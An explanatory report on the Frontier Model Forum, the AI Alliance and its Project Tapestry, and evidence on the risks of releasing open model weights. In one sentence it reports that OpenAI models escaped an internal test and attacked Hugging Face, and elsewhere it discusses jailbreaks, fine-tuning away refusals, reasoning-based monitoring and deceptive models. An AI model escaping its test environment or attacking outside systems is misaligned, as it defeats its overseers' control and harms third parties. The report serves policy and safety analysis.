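The Forum's legal form would let it lobby freely, but it says it doesn't lobby at all. The Alliance's trade association, the AI Open Technology and Advocacy Association, is meant for advocacy, as its name makes clear.

The Frontier Model Forum still tries to inform policy. Its *Publications* page lists five submissions to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Forum also testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June 2026. The federal law that requires lobbyists to register exempts committee testimony and replies to published requests for comment, so the Forum's statement that it does not lobby can be accurate even though officials hear from it regularly. Its members also employ their own lobbyists.

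### How membership shapes the agenda

The Forum's members share problems that few other organisations have. They need to decide what to test before releasing a more capable model, and they see attempts to misuse their services that outsiders do not. Six companies with a legal agreement can also share a working jailbreak in confidence, which would be much harder in a coalition as large and varied as the Alliance.

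Most Alliance members had different needs. In the AI Alliance launch announcement, Varsha Apte of IIT Bombay hoped to help build speech and language models for more languages, accents and dialects. Aitomatic's chief executive, Christopher Nguyen, wanted industrial companies to be able to run models on their own equipment. These members need capable models they can obtain and adapt, and tools to check whether the models work properly. They have little reason to work on thresholds for frontier models they will never train.

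The Forum's publications mostly fit this explanation. By the end of July 2026, it had listed 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates. Judging by their titles, eight were about frameworks, evaluations and safeguards in general, and five were about biology. Most of the others were about cyber risks, the security of AI systems or nuclear security. No title mentioned bias, privacy, jobs or access to AI, and none mentioned releasing weights, even though Meta had been a member for two years.

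But the Forum gives misuse much more attention than loss of control, the danger that an AI system will act against its developers' wishes and they will be unable to stop it. Only one of the 24 titles clearly concerns loss of control: a January 2026 brief on whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. However, the information-sharing agreement covers autonomous capabilities, and the AI Safety Fund has paid for work on deceptive models.

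Some of the Forum's work also serves its members' businesses. In February 2026 it published a brief on "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a closed model's outputs. The rival's model may gain dangerous capabilities without the original safeguards, but it is also a cheaper competing product. The Forum's members would therefore want to prevent this even if it posed no danger to the public.

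In its founding announcement, the Alliance cited its members' existing software for explaining a model's decisions, protecting privacy, resisting hostile inputs and checking for unfairness. These tools suit organisations that use AI to make decisions about ordinary people. None of its six founding objectives mentions biological weapons or loss of control. However, the work on hostile inputs overlaps with the Forum's work on jailbreaks.

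The difference is clear from their work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Alliance's Open Agent Research and Education Lab develops and shares reusable components so that businesses can start using agents sooner. The Forum's 2026 briefs cover how to secure agents and the risks of agents using biological tools.

They also differ in what they are willing to publish. The Alliance shares data, models and tools on principle. In March 2025, the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those developers should keep private. The firm Nemesys Insights used money from the AI Safety Fund to write roughly 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons. As of December 2025, the prompts were unpublished, pending a review of whether they would themselves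 be dangerous.

The Forum's methods also work best for closed models. A company that learns of a jailbreak can add a filter to its own service or retrain the model and replace it for every customer. An open-weight developer can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has fine-tuned away a model's refusals no longer needs a jailbreak, so defenders learn little about the risk from a scale that rates jailbreaks.

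## Who runs the AI Alliance, and what has it produced?

The AI Alliance now consists of a charity and a trade association with more than 200 members between them. IBM has the largest role in running both, while Meta, the other founder, no longer appears on either board. The Alliance has published guides, benchmarks and software, much of it produced by individual members. There is little public evidence of how widely people use its safety tools. Its most ambitious project, Tapestry, is meant to let organisations in different countries train one open model together without pooling their data.

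### From a loose group to two nonprofits

When the Alliance launched in 2023, its founders had not decided whether it needed its own legal body. On 20 June 2025, it announced that it had incorporated as two closely linked nonprofits, a charity and a trade association, partly so that it could raise significant funds (AI Alliance, 2025). The charity manages open-source and scientific projects. The trade association works on advocacy, industry standards and best practices, and has since appeared under several names, including the AI Alliance Association and the Open Source AI Association. Each body has a board, and a steering committee with representatives of 20 member organisations advises on project strategy.

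Membership more than tripled in eighteen months, from 57 at the launch to more than 180 by June 2025. Growth then slowed, with membership reaching 195 in February 2026, according to IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026), and 205 that June.

Membership is by invitation. The Alliance's headline membership total includes both companies that pay dues and organisations that joined the charity for free, so it is a poor guide to how much support the Alliance can draw on.

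### What the dues buy

In January 2026 the AI Alliance listed these annual dues for its trade association:

| Member | Annual dues | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor member, by invitation only | $75,000 | A seat on the programme steering committee, leadership of a working group, a keynote slot, four opinion pieces a year |
| Company with 1,000 or more employees, or a major supporter | $50,000 | A place in any working group, early access to research, two opinion pieces |
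| Company with 100–999 employees, or a supporter | $15,000 | The same, with one opinion piece |
| Company with fewer than 100 employees | $1,250 | A place in any working group and early access to research |

Members could choose anyone to write the opinion pieces, and the Alliance suggested academics. Readers might then mistake an article for a scholar's independent view when a company's dues had paid for the slot.

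By July 2026 the AI Alliance had replaced this scheme with Platinum, Gold, Silver and start-up tiers, without listing prices. Platinum members get a seat on a policy steering committee and Gold members get a vote for the committee, so both tiers get a say in what the association asks of governments. Silver members, which are companies with more than 100 people, get only the baseline benefits, such as working groups, events and publicity. Dues pay for policy work, advocacy and industry programmes, including some lobbying, and the Alliance warns members that they cannot deduct the lobbying share as a business expense.

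These sums are modest for large technology companies. At the January rates, the association would need 40 anchor members to match the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue of $3 million. But the Alliance's 2026 campaign, which covers both nonprofits, aims to raise more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, plus 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing, or 10,000 AI chips running for a year.

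The charity's tax status is unsettled, which may make some potential donors hesitate. The 2025 announcement described it as a registered 501(c)(3), and the Alliance has told members that gifts to it are typically tax-deductible. But according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page in late November 2026, the Internal Revenue Service was still considering the charity's application for recognition. Whether donors can deduct their gifts depends on whether the agency approves the application and when that approval takes effect. A charity can operate while it waits, and nothing in the notice suggests a problem with the application.

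### Meta's empty seats

IBM and Meta were supposed to lead the two nonprofits together. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, would co-chair each board with a Meta representative, whom the June 2025 announcement did not name. Ten months later, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's name on both boards. By August 2026, the page no longer mentioned Meta. The table shows which boards each organisation was on at the three dates.

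| Organisation | June 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Both, as co-chair | Both | Both |
| Meta | Both, as co-chair (nobody named) | Both ("To be announced") | Neither |
| ETH Zurich | Charity (nobody named) | Charity ("To be announced") | Neither |
| ServiceNow | Association | Association | Neither |
| Aitomatic | Association | Association | Charity |
| BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | Charity | Charity | Charity |

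Neither Meta nor the Alliance appears to have explained the change publicly. No one from Meta appears on any of the three lists, so the company may never have filled the seats. Meta was changing its policy on releasing models during this period, but no public statement connects the two changes. ETH Zurich and ServiceNow also disappeared from the boards between April and August, which suggests a wider reshuffle.

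As far as outsiders can tell, Meta is still in the Alliance. In February 2026 its head of public policy in Indonesia, Berni Moestafa, welcomed the Alliance's expansion there and spoke of "our partnership with IBM". The Alliance still listed Meta as a member in July. In November the Alliance's website still carried Nick Clegg's 2023 statement of support, but this is weak evidence because the same page listed Emad Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI, a job he left in March 2024. Meta seems to have little part in the Alliance's newest work. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* names about 50 people who attended a planning workshop in May 2026, in Paris or online. They include staff of AMD, Red Hat and Nvidia (which had stayed out of the Alliance in 2023) and Jie Tang of the Chinese model series GLM, but nobody from Meta.

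The best-known link between Meta and the Alliance is now Yann LeCun, who left Meta to co-found the start-up AMI Labs and became the Alliance's chief science advisor in April 2026.

IBM's role is much easier to see. Annunziata chairs the charity, and two other IBM employees, Dean Wampler and Agata Ferretti, lead the Alliance's technology strategy and its European work. The Alliance has held events at IBM's New York offices. In 2025 it expected the boards of both the charity and the association, which lobbies on behalf of the industry, to grow to reflect more organisations and parts of the world. By August 2026 the charity's board had shrunk from six seats to five, not counting LeCun as an adviser, and the association's from four to one. If the list of directors is complete, the association's only director is an IBM employee.

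### What became of the early promises

The founders' most concrete promise was a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools. The Alliance's first major output on safety was a more basic guide, published in June 2024. According to the AI Alliance's *Getting started with AI trust and safety*, the guide is for developers and business leaders who are fairly new to the subject. It defines common terms, describes several leading education and technology projects, and recommends ways to build safety into an application. This could help a company that is installing its first open-weight model. But vetting the projects would be much harder than describing them, because it would mean testing whether the tools work.

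Few people seem to have engaged with the guide on GitHub, where the Alliance keeps the source text and invites contributions. *trust-safety-user-guide*, a page on the open-source project tracker Good First Issue, recorded 14 stars and four forks in December 2025. A star is a user's bookmark, and a fork is a copy that someone makes to change. SrcLog's *trust-safety-user-guide* recorded 15 stars and five forks the following April. The guide may have many more readers, since people can read it on its website without doing either, but these are tiny numbers for a document backed by a coalition of 200 organisations. The Alliance has at least maintained the guide, making changes as late as December 2025, almost a year and a half after publication.

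In 2024 the Alliance also invited universities, companies and start-ups to propose new ways of evaluating AI. At the end of that year it surveyed 100 members about their safety practices. Some named commercial or open tools, such as Citadel Lens and IBM's Granite Guardian, while others had built their own. When the Alliance asked what the survey had missed, members mentioned autonomous agents, the trustworthiness of data and its suppliers, and evaluations for particular uses. By June 2025 agents were one of the Alliance's main areas of work.

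A larger evaluation effort began in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)* promised a comprehensive list of the things people might want to test, from hate speech to whether a model's output serves the user's goals. The *TSEI Overview* explains how developers would use the results. A bank, for example, could use a leaderboard to find evaluations suited to its business and see the scores of popular open models. It could then download the settings, run the same tests on its system with standard open-source software, and add its own tests.

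The plan depends on wide adoption, because a leaderboard is useful only if people submit models and keep the tests current. The Alliance does not seem to have published how many developers use its evaluation tools.

The Alliance has since published posts on more specialised benchmarks. GEO-Bench-2 tests AI for geographic data, such as satellite images. CUBE is meant to spare developers from repeatedly adapting the same benchmark. Once someone wraps a benchmark in a common format, others can use it to test their own agents.

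It is hard to judge how much credit the Alliance deserves for its open data and models, because its members do most of the work. Its projects include Docling, which converts PDFs and other documents into a form that AI systems can use, and SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry. The Alliance names IBM Research as Docling's principal developer and Aitomatic as one of SemiKong's. IBM and Aitomatic might well have built these tools anyway. The Alliance now sorts projects into "supported" ones, which a member controls, and "core" ones, which the Alliance itself governs and hosts. It offers core projects help with computing power, fundraising, legal work and security. The core projects are therefore better evidence of the Alliance's own contribution.

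The Alliance has done less about its promise to encourage a wider choice of chips. In June 2025 it announced its main focus areas as agents, safety and governance, open data and models, and evaluation, with no mention of hardware. On education, it started a working group on skills in 2024 and later announced a partnership with the National AI Research Resource pilot, the National Science Foundation's programme for academics.

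By June 2026, Annunziata counted more than 100 projects, according to the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*. The total includes projects that members run themselves, and a short guide adds as much to it as a major piece of software.

### How Project Tapestry is supposed to work

The Alliance launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 because people who download an open-weight model have no say in how its developer trained it. On the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, LeCun says, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The developer chooses the training data, which includes little text in most of the world's languages. At the Alliance's June event, one speaker estimated that about 5% of people speak English as their first language, and two speakers estimated that English makes up 40% to 50% of the text on the web.

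A country can build its own model, but few have enough money, chips and data to compete with the leading developers. The Alliance argues that people will not use a weak model merely because their own government controls it. It wants many organisations to build one strong base model together, from which each can make a "sovereign" version that it owns and controls.

Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect and the head of Aitomatic, also wants to protect participants from what he calls capture. He says a participant should never lose access to something because another organisation "changed their business model or their strategy". Downloaded weights already give some protection, but the developer can stop releasing new ones, and an old model soon falls behind.

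Tapestry would train a model in repeated rounds:

1. A central group, the core, sends the current base model to every participating site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data, which stays on its own computers.
3. The site sends back its new weights, or just the changes to them.
4. The core reviews the contributions and merges them into a new base model.
5. The core sends out the new base model, and the next round begins.

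At any point, a participant can take the base model and train its own version without sending anything back. Participants can also choose how much data to share. Some may publish their data, and others may let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it. A hospital or government agency might keep its data on its own systems and send only weight changes, or use the data only to train a private version of the model.

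The merge is easiest to follow with a model that has only one weight. Suppose it starts at 1.00 and two sites have equal amounts of data. Site A trains its copy and ends at 1.40, a change of +0.40. Site B ends at 0.80, a change of −0.20. The core averages the two changes and adds the result to the starting value:

1.00 + (0.40 − 0.20) / 2 = 1.10

Both sites begin the next round at 1.10. This value reflects the data at both sites, although neither has received the other's data. A real merge does the same for billions of weights.

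The core could also weight each site's change by how much data the site has, instead of averaging the changes equally. If site A had three times as much data, its change would count three times as much, and the result would be 1.00 + (3 × 0.40 − 0.20) / 4 = 1.25. The choice between these rules is political as well as technical, because it decides whose data shapes the model most. A country with little digitised text would have little influence if changes were weighted by data.

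Wampler told the Paris workshop that, besides an averaging formula, the core would need people to review each contribution, as the maintainers of open-source software do, and a record of every change so that it could undo a bad one. In the example with equal shares, site B contributed −0.10 to the merged value. If site B's data turned out to be faulty, the core could remove that contribution and get 1.20. Removing it several rounds later would be much harder, because site A would by then have trained from merged values that included it.

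The basic method, federated learning, dates from 2017. The Alliance's contribution is to try it across separate organisations that have different laws and hardware, with no single authority over the training. Companies that train one model across their own data centres avoid most of the problems this creates.

Keeping the data at each site does not make it completely private. If site B had trained on a single patient's record, the change of −0.20 would come entirely from that record, and someone who saw the change could learn something about the patient. Large models can also memorise passages from their training data and repeat them later. Wampler has called this one of the hard parts of the project. According to the technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, a provisional work group is responsible for studying what weight changes reveal. The group is also considering defences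 such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, usually at some loss of quality.

### What the first tests found

The Alliance completed the first tests, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026 at four sites in India, Australia and the United States. BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian AI effort, and Monash University in Australia took part. The other members of the consortium were Aitomatic, Stony Brook University and Flower Labs. The sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, not training data.

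The most useful result is that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the resulting model about a third worse. This makes sense because the models drift further apart the longer the sites train them separately, and the average of two good models can be a bad one. Suppose a model's answer is the square of its single weight and the correct answer is 4. Site A could settle on a weight of 2 and site B on −2. Both weights give the right answer, but their average is 0, which gives the wrong one. Frequent merges make this less likely by keeping the sites' weights close together.

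Merging more often also means sending more data. One copy of Alibaba's 470-gigabyte model would take just over an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the changes or sending only some of them. But a consortium that includes universities and public agencies with ordinary connections will still find it harder to merge often than a company with private links between its data centres.

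Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site, which had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished processing its data first. By then it had merged only a couple of updates from its partner, so its model learned little from the Australian data. If well-equipped sites finish before the others can contribute, Tapestry's shared model will mostly reflect the participants that least needed a consortium. The core could make fast sites wait, but then expensive chips would stand idle.

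The system coped well with broken connections. When one site dropped out, the other kept training with the latest update it had received, and no site waited longer than a set limit for another.

The Alliance also tested whether further training on material from a particular culture would make a model reflect that culture. The training changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. For instance, a model might give more traditional answers to a questionnaire about family duty but still give the same advice as before to a user arguing with a parent. Most people use models for this kind of help, so the survey results are weak evidence of whether the training worked.

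This finding is awkward for the project because cultural fit is one of its main attractions for governments. In June the AI Alliance had announced it was already making progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. If it measured that progress with surveys, Vietnamese users might not notice much difference. To its credit, the Alliance published the negative result prominently, under the heading "What didn't work".

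Milestone Zero was a small trial. The Alliance describes its next task as moving "from two nodes to many", which suggests that each experiment linked only two sites. The trial showed that separate institutions can run the process, but it is little evidence that a consortium can build a model as good as those of the leading developers.

### Milestone One and the road to a frontier model

The next stage, Milestone One, was due to run from September to November 2026, with Common Crawl, the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined and the mobile operators' association GSMA joining. The participants planned to train across more sites, work out how often to merge when some sites have much better hardware than others, and look for cultural training that changes behaviour. They also wanted to turn a first draft of the data rules into a framework that partners could sign.

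The Alliance had not reported any results from Milestone One by 30 November. Its project page still described the work as a plan, and its most recent post, from 5 November, was about a design by BharatGen, IBM and the cloud company NxtGen for Indian AI infrastructure. The Alliance may have had results that it had not yet written up. It published its post on Milestone Zero nine days after completing that milestone.

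According to the roadmap, the consortium will train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026, and partners will make their first sovereign versions of it. Businesses and governments would start using Tapestry models in the first half of 2027. The Alliance would attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than the summer of 2027, and only if it has secured enough computing power, data and money.

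## What does the evidence say about the risks of releasing weights?

A developer that publishes weights can't recall them, can't stop people from training away the safeguards, and can't see what they do with the model. The evidence for these claims is strong, and prominent supporters of open weights accept them. There is much less evidence about how much harm any particular release adds. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that its open-weight model would add little harm, but the best open-weight models are now far more capable than that one.

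### The case for keeping dangerous models closed

The argument against releasing the most dangerous models has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can train away the safeguards.
3. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies, so it can't detect misuse or cut off the people responsible.
4. Some models are capable enough, or soon will be, that misuse under these conditions would do more harm than the release does good.
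5. Therefore, developers should not release the weights of those models.

The first three premises are true of every open-weight model, including harmless ones. Few people would worry that the developer of a small translation model can't recall it. The conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise, and most of the disagreement is about which models it applies to.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports the first three premises. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Websites such as Hugging Face can take down a dangerous model, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. These copies also make flaws hard to repair, since the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

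Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. A shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products could make it refuse fewer dangerous requests without noticing. They also point out that a closed service can put a hidden mark on everything it generates, while people who run their own copy of a model can remove the mark, which makes fake images and recordings harder to identify.

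Closed models are not secure either. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The company running the model can at least notice the attempts, close the account and repair the weakness. Thieves could also steal closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case by December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some accidents can happen without anyone obtaining the weights. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's own models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face.

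### The case for release

Supporters of open weights argue that release allows outside scrutiny, helps defenders, protects privacy, increases competition and spreads power. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines most of these benefits and finds limits to several.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking permission, look inside it while it runs, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, which makes published research on them impossible to repeat. But some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, also requires the training data, which most open-weight developers don't publish. Releasing the weights also doesn't guarantee that anyone will scrutinize the model.

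The defensive argument for releasing weights is that security teams can run a model on their own machines and adapt it to their own systems. They can search confidential code for flaws without sending it to another company or relying on a provider that might refuse the request or withdraw the service. Hospitals and banks have similar reasons to keep their data in-house.

Open weights also let small companies build products on a capable model that they couldn't afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues think this could make the market less concentrated, though open developers have a lasting disadvantage because they usually don't see the conversations and feedback that closed developers use to improve their models. There is also a broader argument about power. A closed developer alone decides what its model will and won't do for all its users, while open weights let other people make different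 choices.

Some of these benefits don't require a full release. Tse and colleagues suggest alternatives such as access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users only, and gradual release to larger groups. A university laboratory could do most of its safety research this way, but a small company in a country the developer has no interest in might never get approval, and someone would still have to decide who gets access. These schemes can provide much of the scrutiny, but they do little about the concentration of power.

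### What both sides accept

None of these benefits contradicts the first three premises. Kapoor and colleagues included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, all of which have campaigned for open models or released them. They still listed the inability to withdraw a model or to monitor its use among the distinctive properties of open models, and agreed that users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

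One of the leading open-weight developers has since accepted the fourth premise and the conclusion too. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the name that Zhipu uses abroad. They sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model for harmful purposes, and the developer can publish the weights.
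- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can assess the service customers will use, including its filters and monitoring, while an open-weight developer has to consider the most dangerous version a well-funded group could make from the weights. Few groups have the computers and skills to modify the largest models, but any one of them can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

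Z.AI took a similar approach when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, three months before the framework appeared. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The two sides largely agree about what happens when a developer releases weights, and at least some developers on both sides agree that past some point they should not be released. They disagree about where that point is and who should decide. Z.AI's framework does not bind any other company, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safety standards and practices across the industry as uneven.

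Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. That may be true of current models, but their own point about irreversibility seems to apply here too. Nobody could switch off every copy of an open-weight model that started to behave dangerously, as a developer could with a closed model.

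### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do, is the usual way to ask whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea, which came from an earlier policy brief, into a method for assessing releases. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), it has six steps:

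1. Specify the threat, such as who might attack and how.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how good the existing defences are.
4. Look for evidence that releasing the weights adds to the risk.
5. Judge how difficult it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. A study might show that a model can give someone dangerous information, but not check whether a search engine would have done the same. This lack of evidence did not show that the risk was low. They did think it was low in a few cases, such as using models to find software flaws automatically, but they were writing in February 2024 about much weaker models.

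Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital computer systems, and each has a 2% chance of success using search engines and ordinary hacking software. About 20 succeed. If a developer then releases an open-weight model that raises each person's chance to 5%, about 50 succeed. The baseline is 2%, the added probability is three percentage points, and the release causes about 30 more break-ins a year.

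The result changes if attackers already have access to other AI models. Suppose a closed model is just as helpful as the new one, but its safeguards stop half of the attackers. Those who get past the safeguards have a 5% chance of success and the rest still have 2%, for an average of 3.5%. The table compares this case with the original one and two others, all with the same invented release.

| What attackers already have | Break-ins a year before the release | After the release | Added by the release |
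|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Also an equally helpful closed model whose safeguards stop half of them | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Also a slightly weaker open-weight model, which gives everyone a 4.5% chance | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Also an equally helpful closed model whose safeguards stop nobody | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The same release looks harmful in the first row and harmless in the last. Oddly, this means that releasing an open model seems safer when closed models have worse safeguards. A closed developer that trusts its safeguards should therefore expect a larger marginal risk from open models than a critic who thinks those safeguards are useless.

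Assessing only marginal risk can also miss a gradual increase. If ten releases in a row each add half a percentage point, the chance of success rises from 2% to 7%, and break-ins rise from 20 to 70 a year. Each developer could truthfully report that its model added only five break-ins a year. Bengio and colleagues warn about this, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the total has become too large.

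Finally, the calculation should include defence. If hospitals used the new model to repair their systems so well that each attacker's chance of success fell to 1.5%, there would be 15 break-ins a year, fewer than before any AI model was available. That depends on whether hospitals repair their systems faster than attackers learn to use the model.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

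Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how much harm someone could do with the weights. They fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then tested it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Earlier developers had mostly measured how often a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what happens after someone removes the refusals.

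The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They compared the modified model with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its safety framework, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

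After further training, the model refused almost no dangerous requests, and its general abilities were largely unaffected. This is direct evidence for the second premise of the closed argument, and it comes from a developer that had good reason to want its safeguards to last.

The results on capability were more favourable to release. On the four biology tests OpenAI used, the modified model beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests by SecureBio, including the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

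The hacking results were weaker. The extra training made little difference, and the model scored below o3 on every test. Neither the OpenAI models nor the modified versions completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system probably couldn't do so unnoticed.

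OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study's baselines affect this conclusion in both directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. For the closed baseline, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who got past all its safeguards, as in the last row of the invented example. Real attackers do not always succeed, so this comparison probably makes gpt-oss look safer than it was.

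The study is also getting old. Most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches, and newer models are much better at long tasks. In July 2025 OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Open-weight models have since trailed closed ones by less than a year on most measures, so the best of them have probably now matched that model's general ability. They may still be less capable in biology, especially if their developers filtered the training data, but the gpt-oss result can't show that a late-2026 model is safe. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then probably need new safeguards.

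### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information but leaves that information in the weights, so a little more training can bring it out again. If developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has less to recover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. A simple program flagged documents containing suspicious words, such as "pathogen". In some versions, a small AI model then read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed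 about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless, but answering them takes some of the background knowledge that a biological attack would require. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

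The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as the best alternatives the researchers tested. This is probably the best evidence so far that an open-weight developer can build a lasting safeguard.

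However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool. Combining filtering with another safeguard helped, but none of the defences worked against attackers who combined several approaches. The 300 million tokens are also about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the models, so a well-funded attacker could use far more. A larger model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, which the experiment could not test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about 400 times as large as the models in the study.

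Mild filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology text, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all of the relevant material, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

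Thorough filtering also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, but a model that knows little about pathogens will be less useful to someone developing a vaccine. The problem is probably worse for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models in the world. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks because it did not want the release to push the limits of what freely available models could do. It also trained a version with that material included for comparison. In the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Maier called Moonshot's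 account of the change unusually frank for a product launch.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but the released version still solved 81%. The table compares the released model with the alternatives.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Released model (81%) compared with it |
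|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

Moonshot's release is an example of the baseline problem. Anyone could already download a DeepSeek model that did better on the test, so compared with that model, Moonshot's release added no risk. Compared with Moonshot's previous model, the new one is almost two and a half times as good at exploiting software. If DeepSeek used the same reasoning for its next release, and Moonshot then did so again, the hacking ability of open-weight models could keep rising without any company having to admit that it had increased the risk.

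The modest effect is not surprising, because a model that is good at programming has learned how software works, and therefore a lot about how it breaks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. If Moonshot filtered only the data for this additional training, anything K3 had already learned about cyberattacks stayed in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, so their finding that the safeguard lasts may not apply to Kimi.

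Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so outsiders can now test whether further training restores the missing skills. No results from such tests seem to have appeared in the first month. The 81% measures only what the model can do as released, and a skilled attacker might get more out of it.

### Which claims hold up

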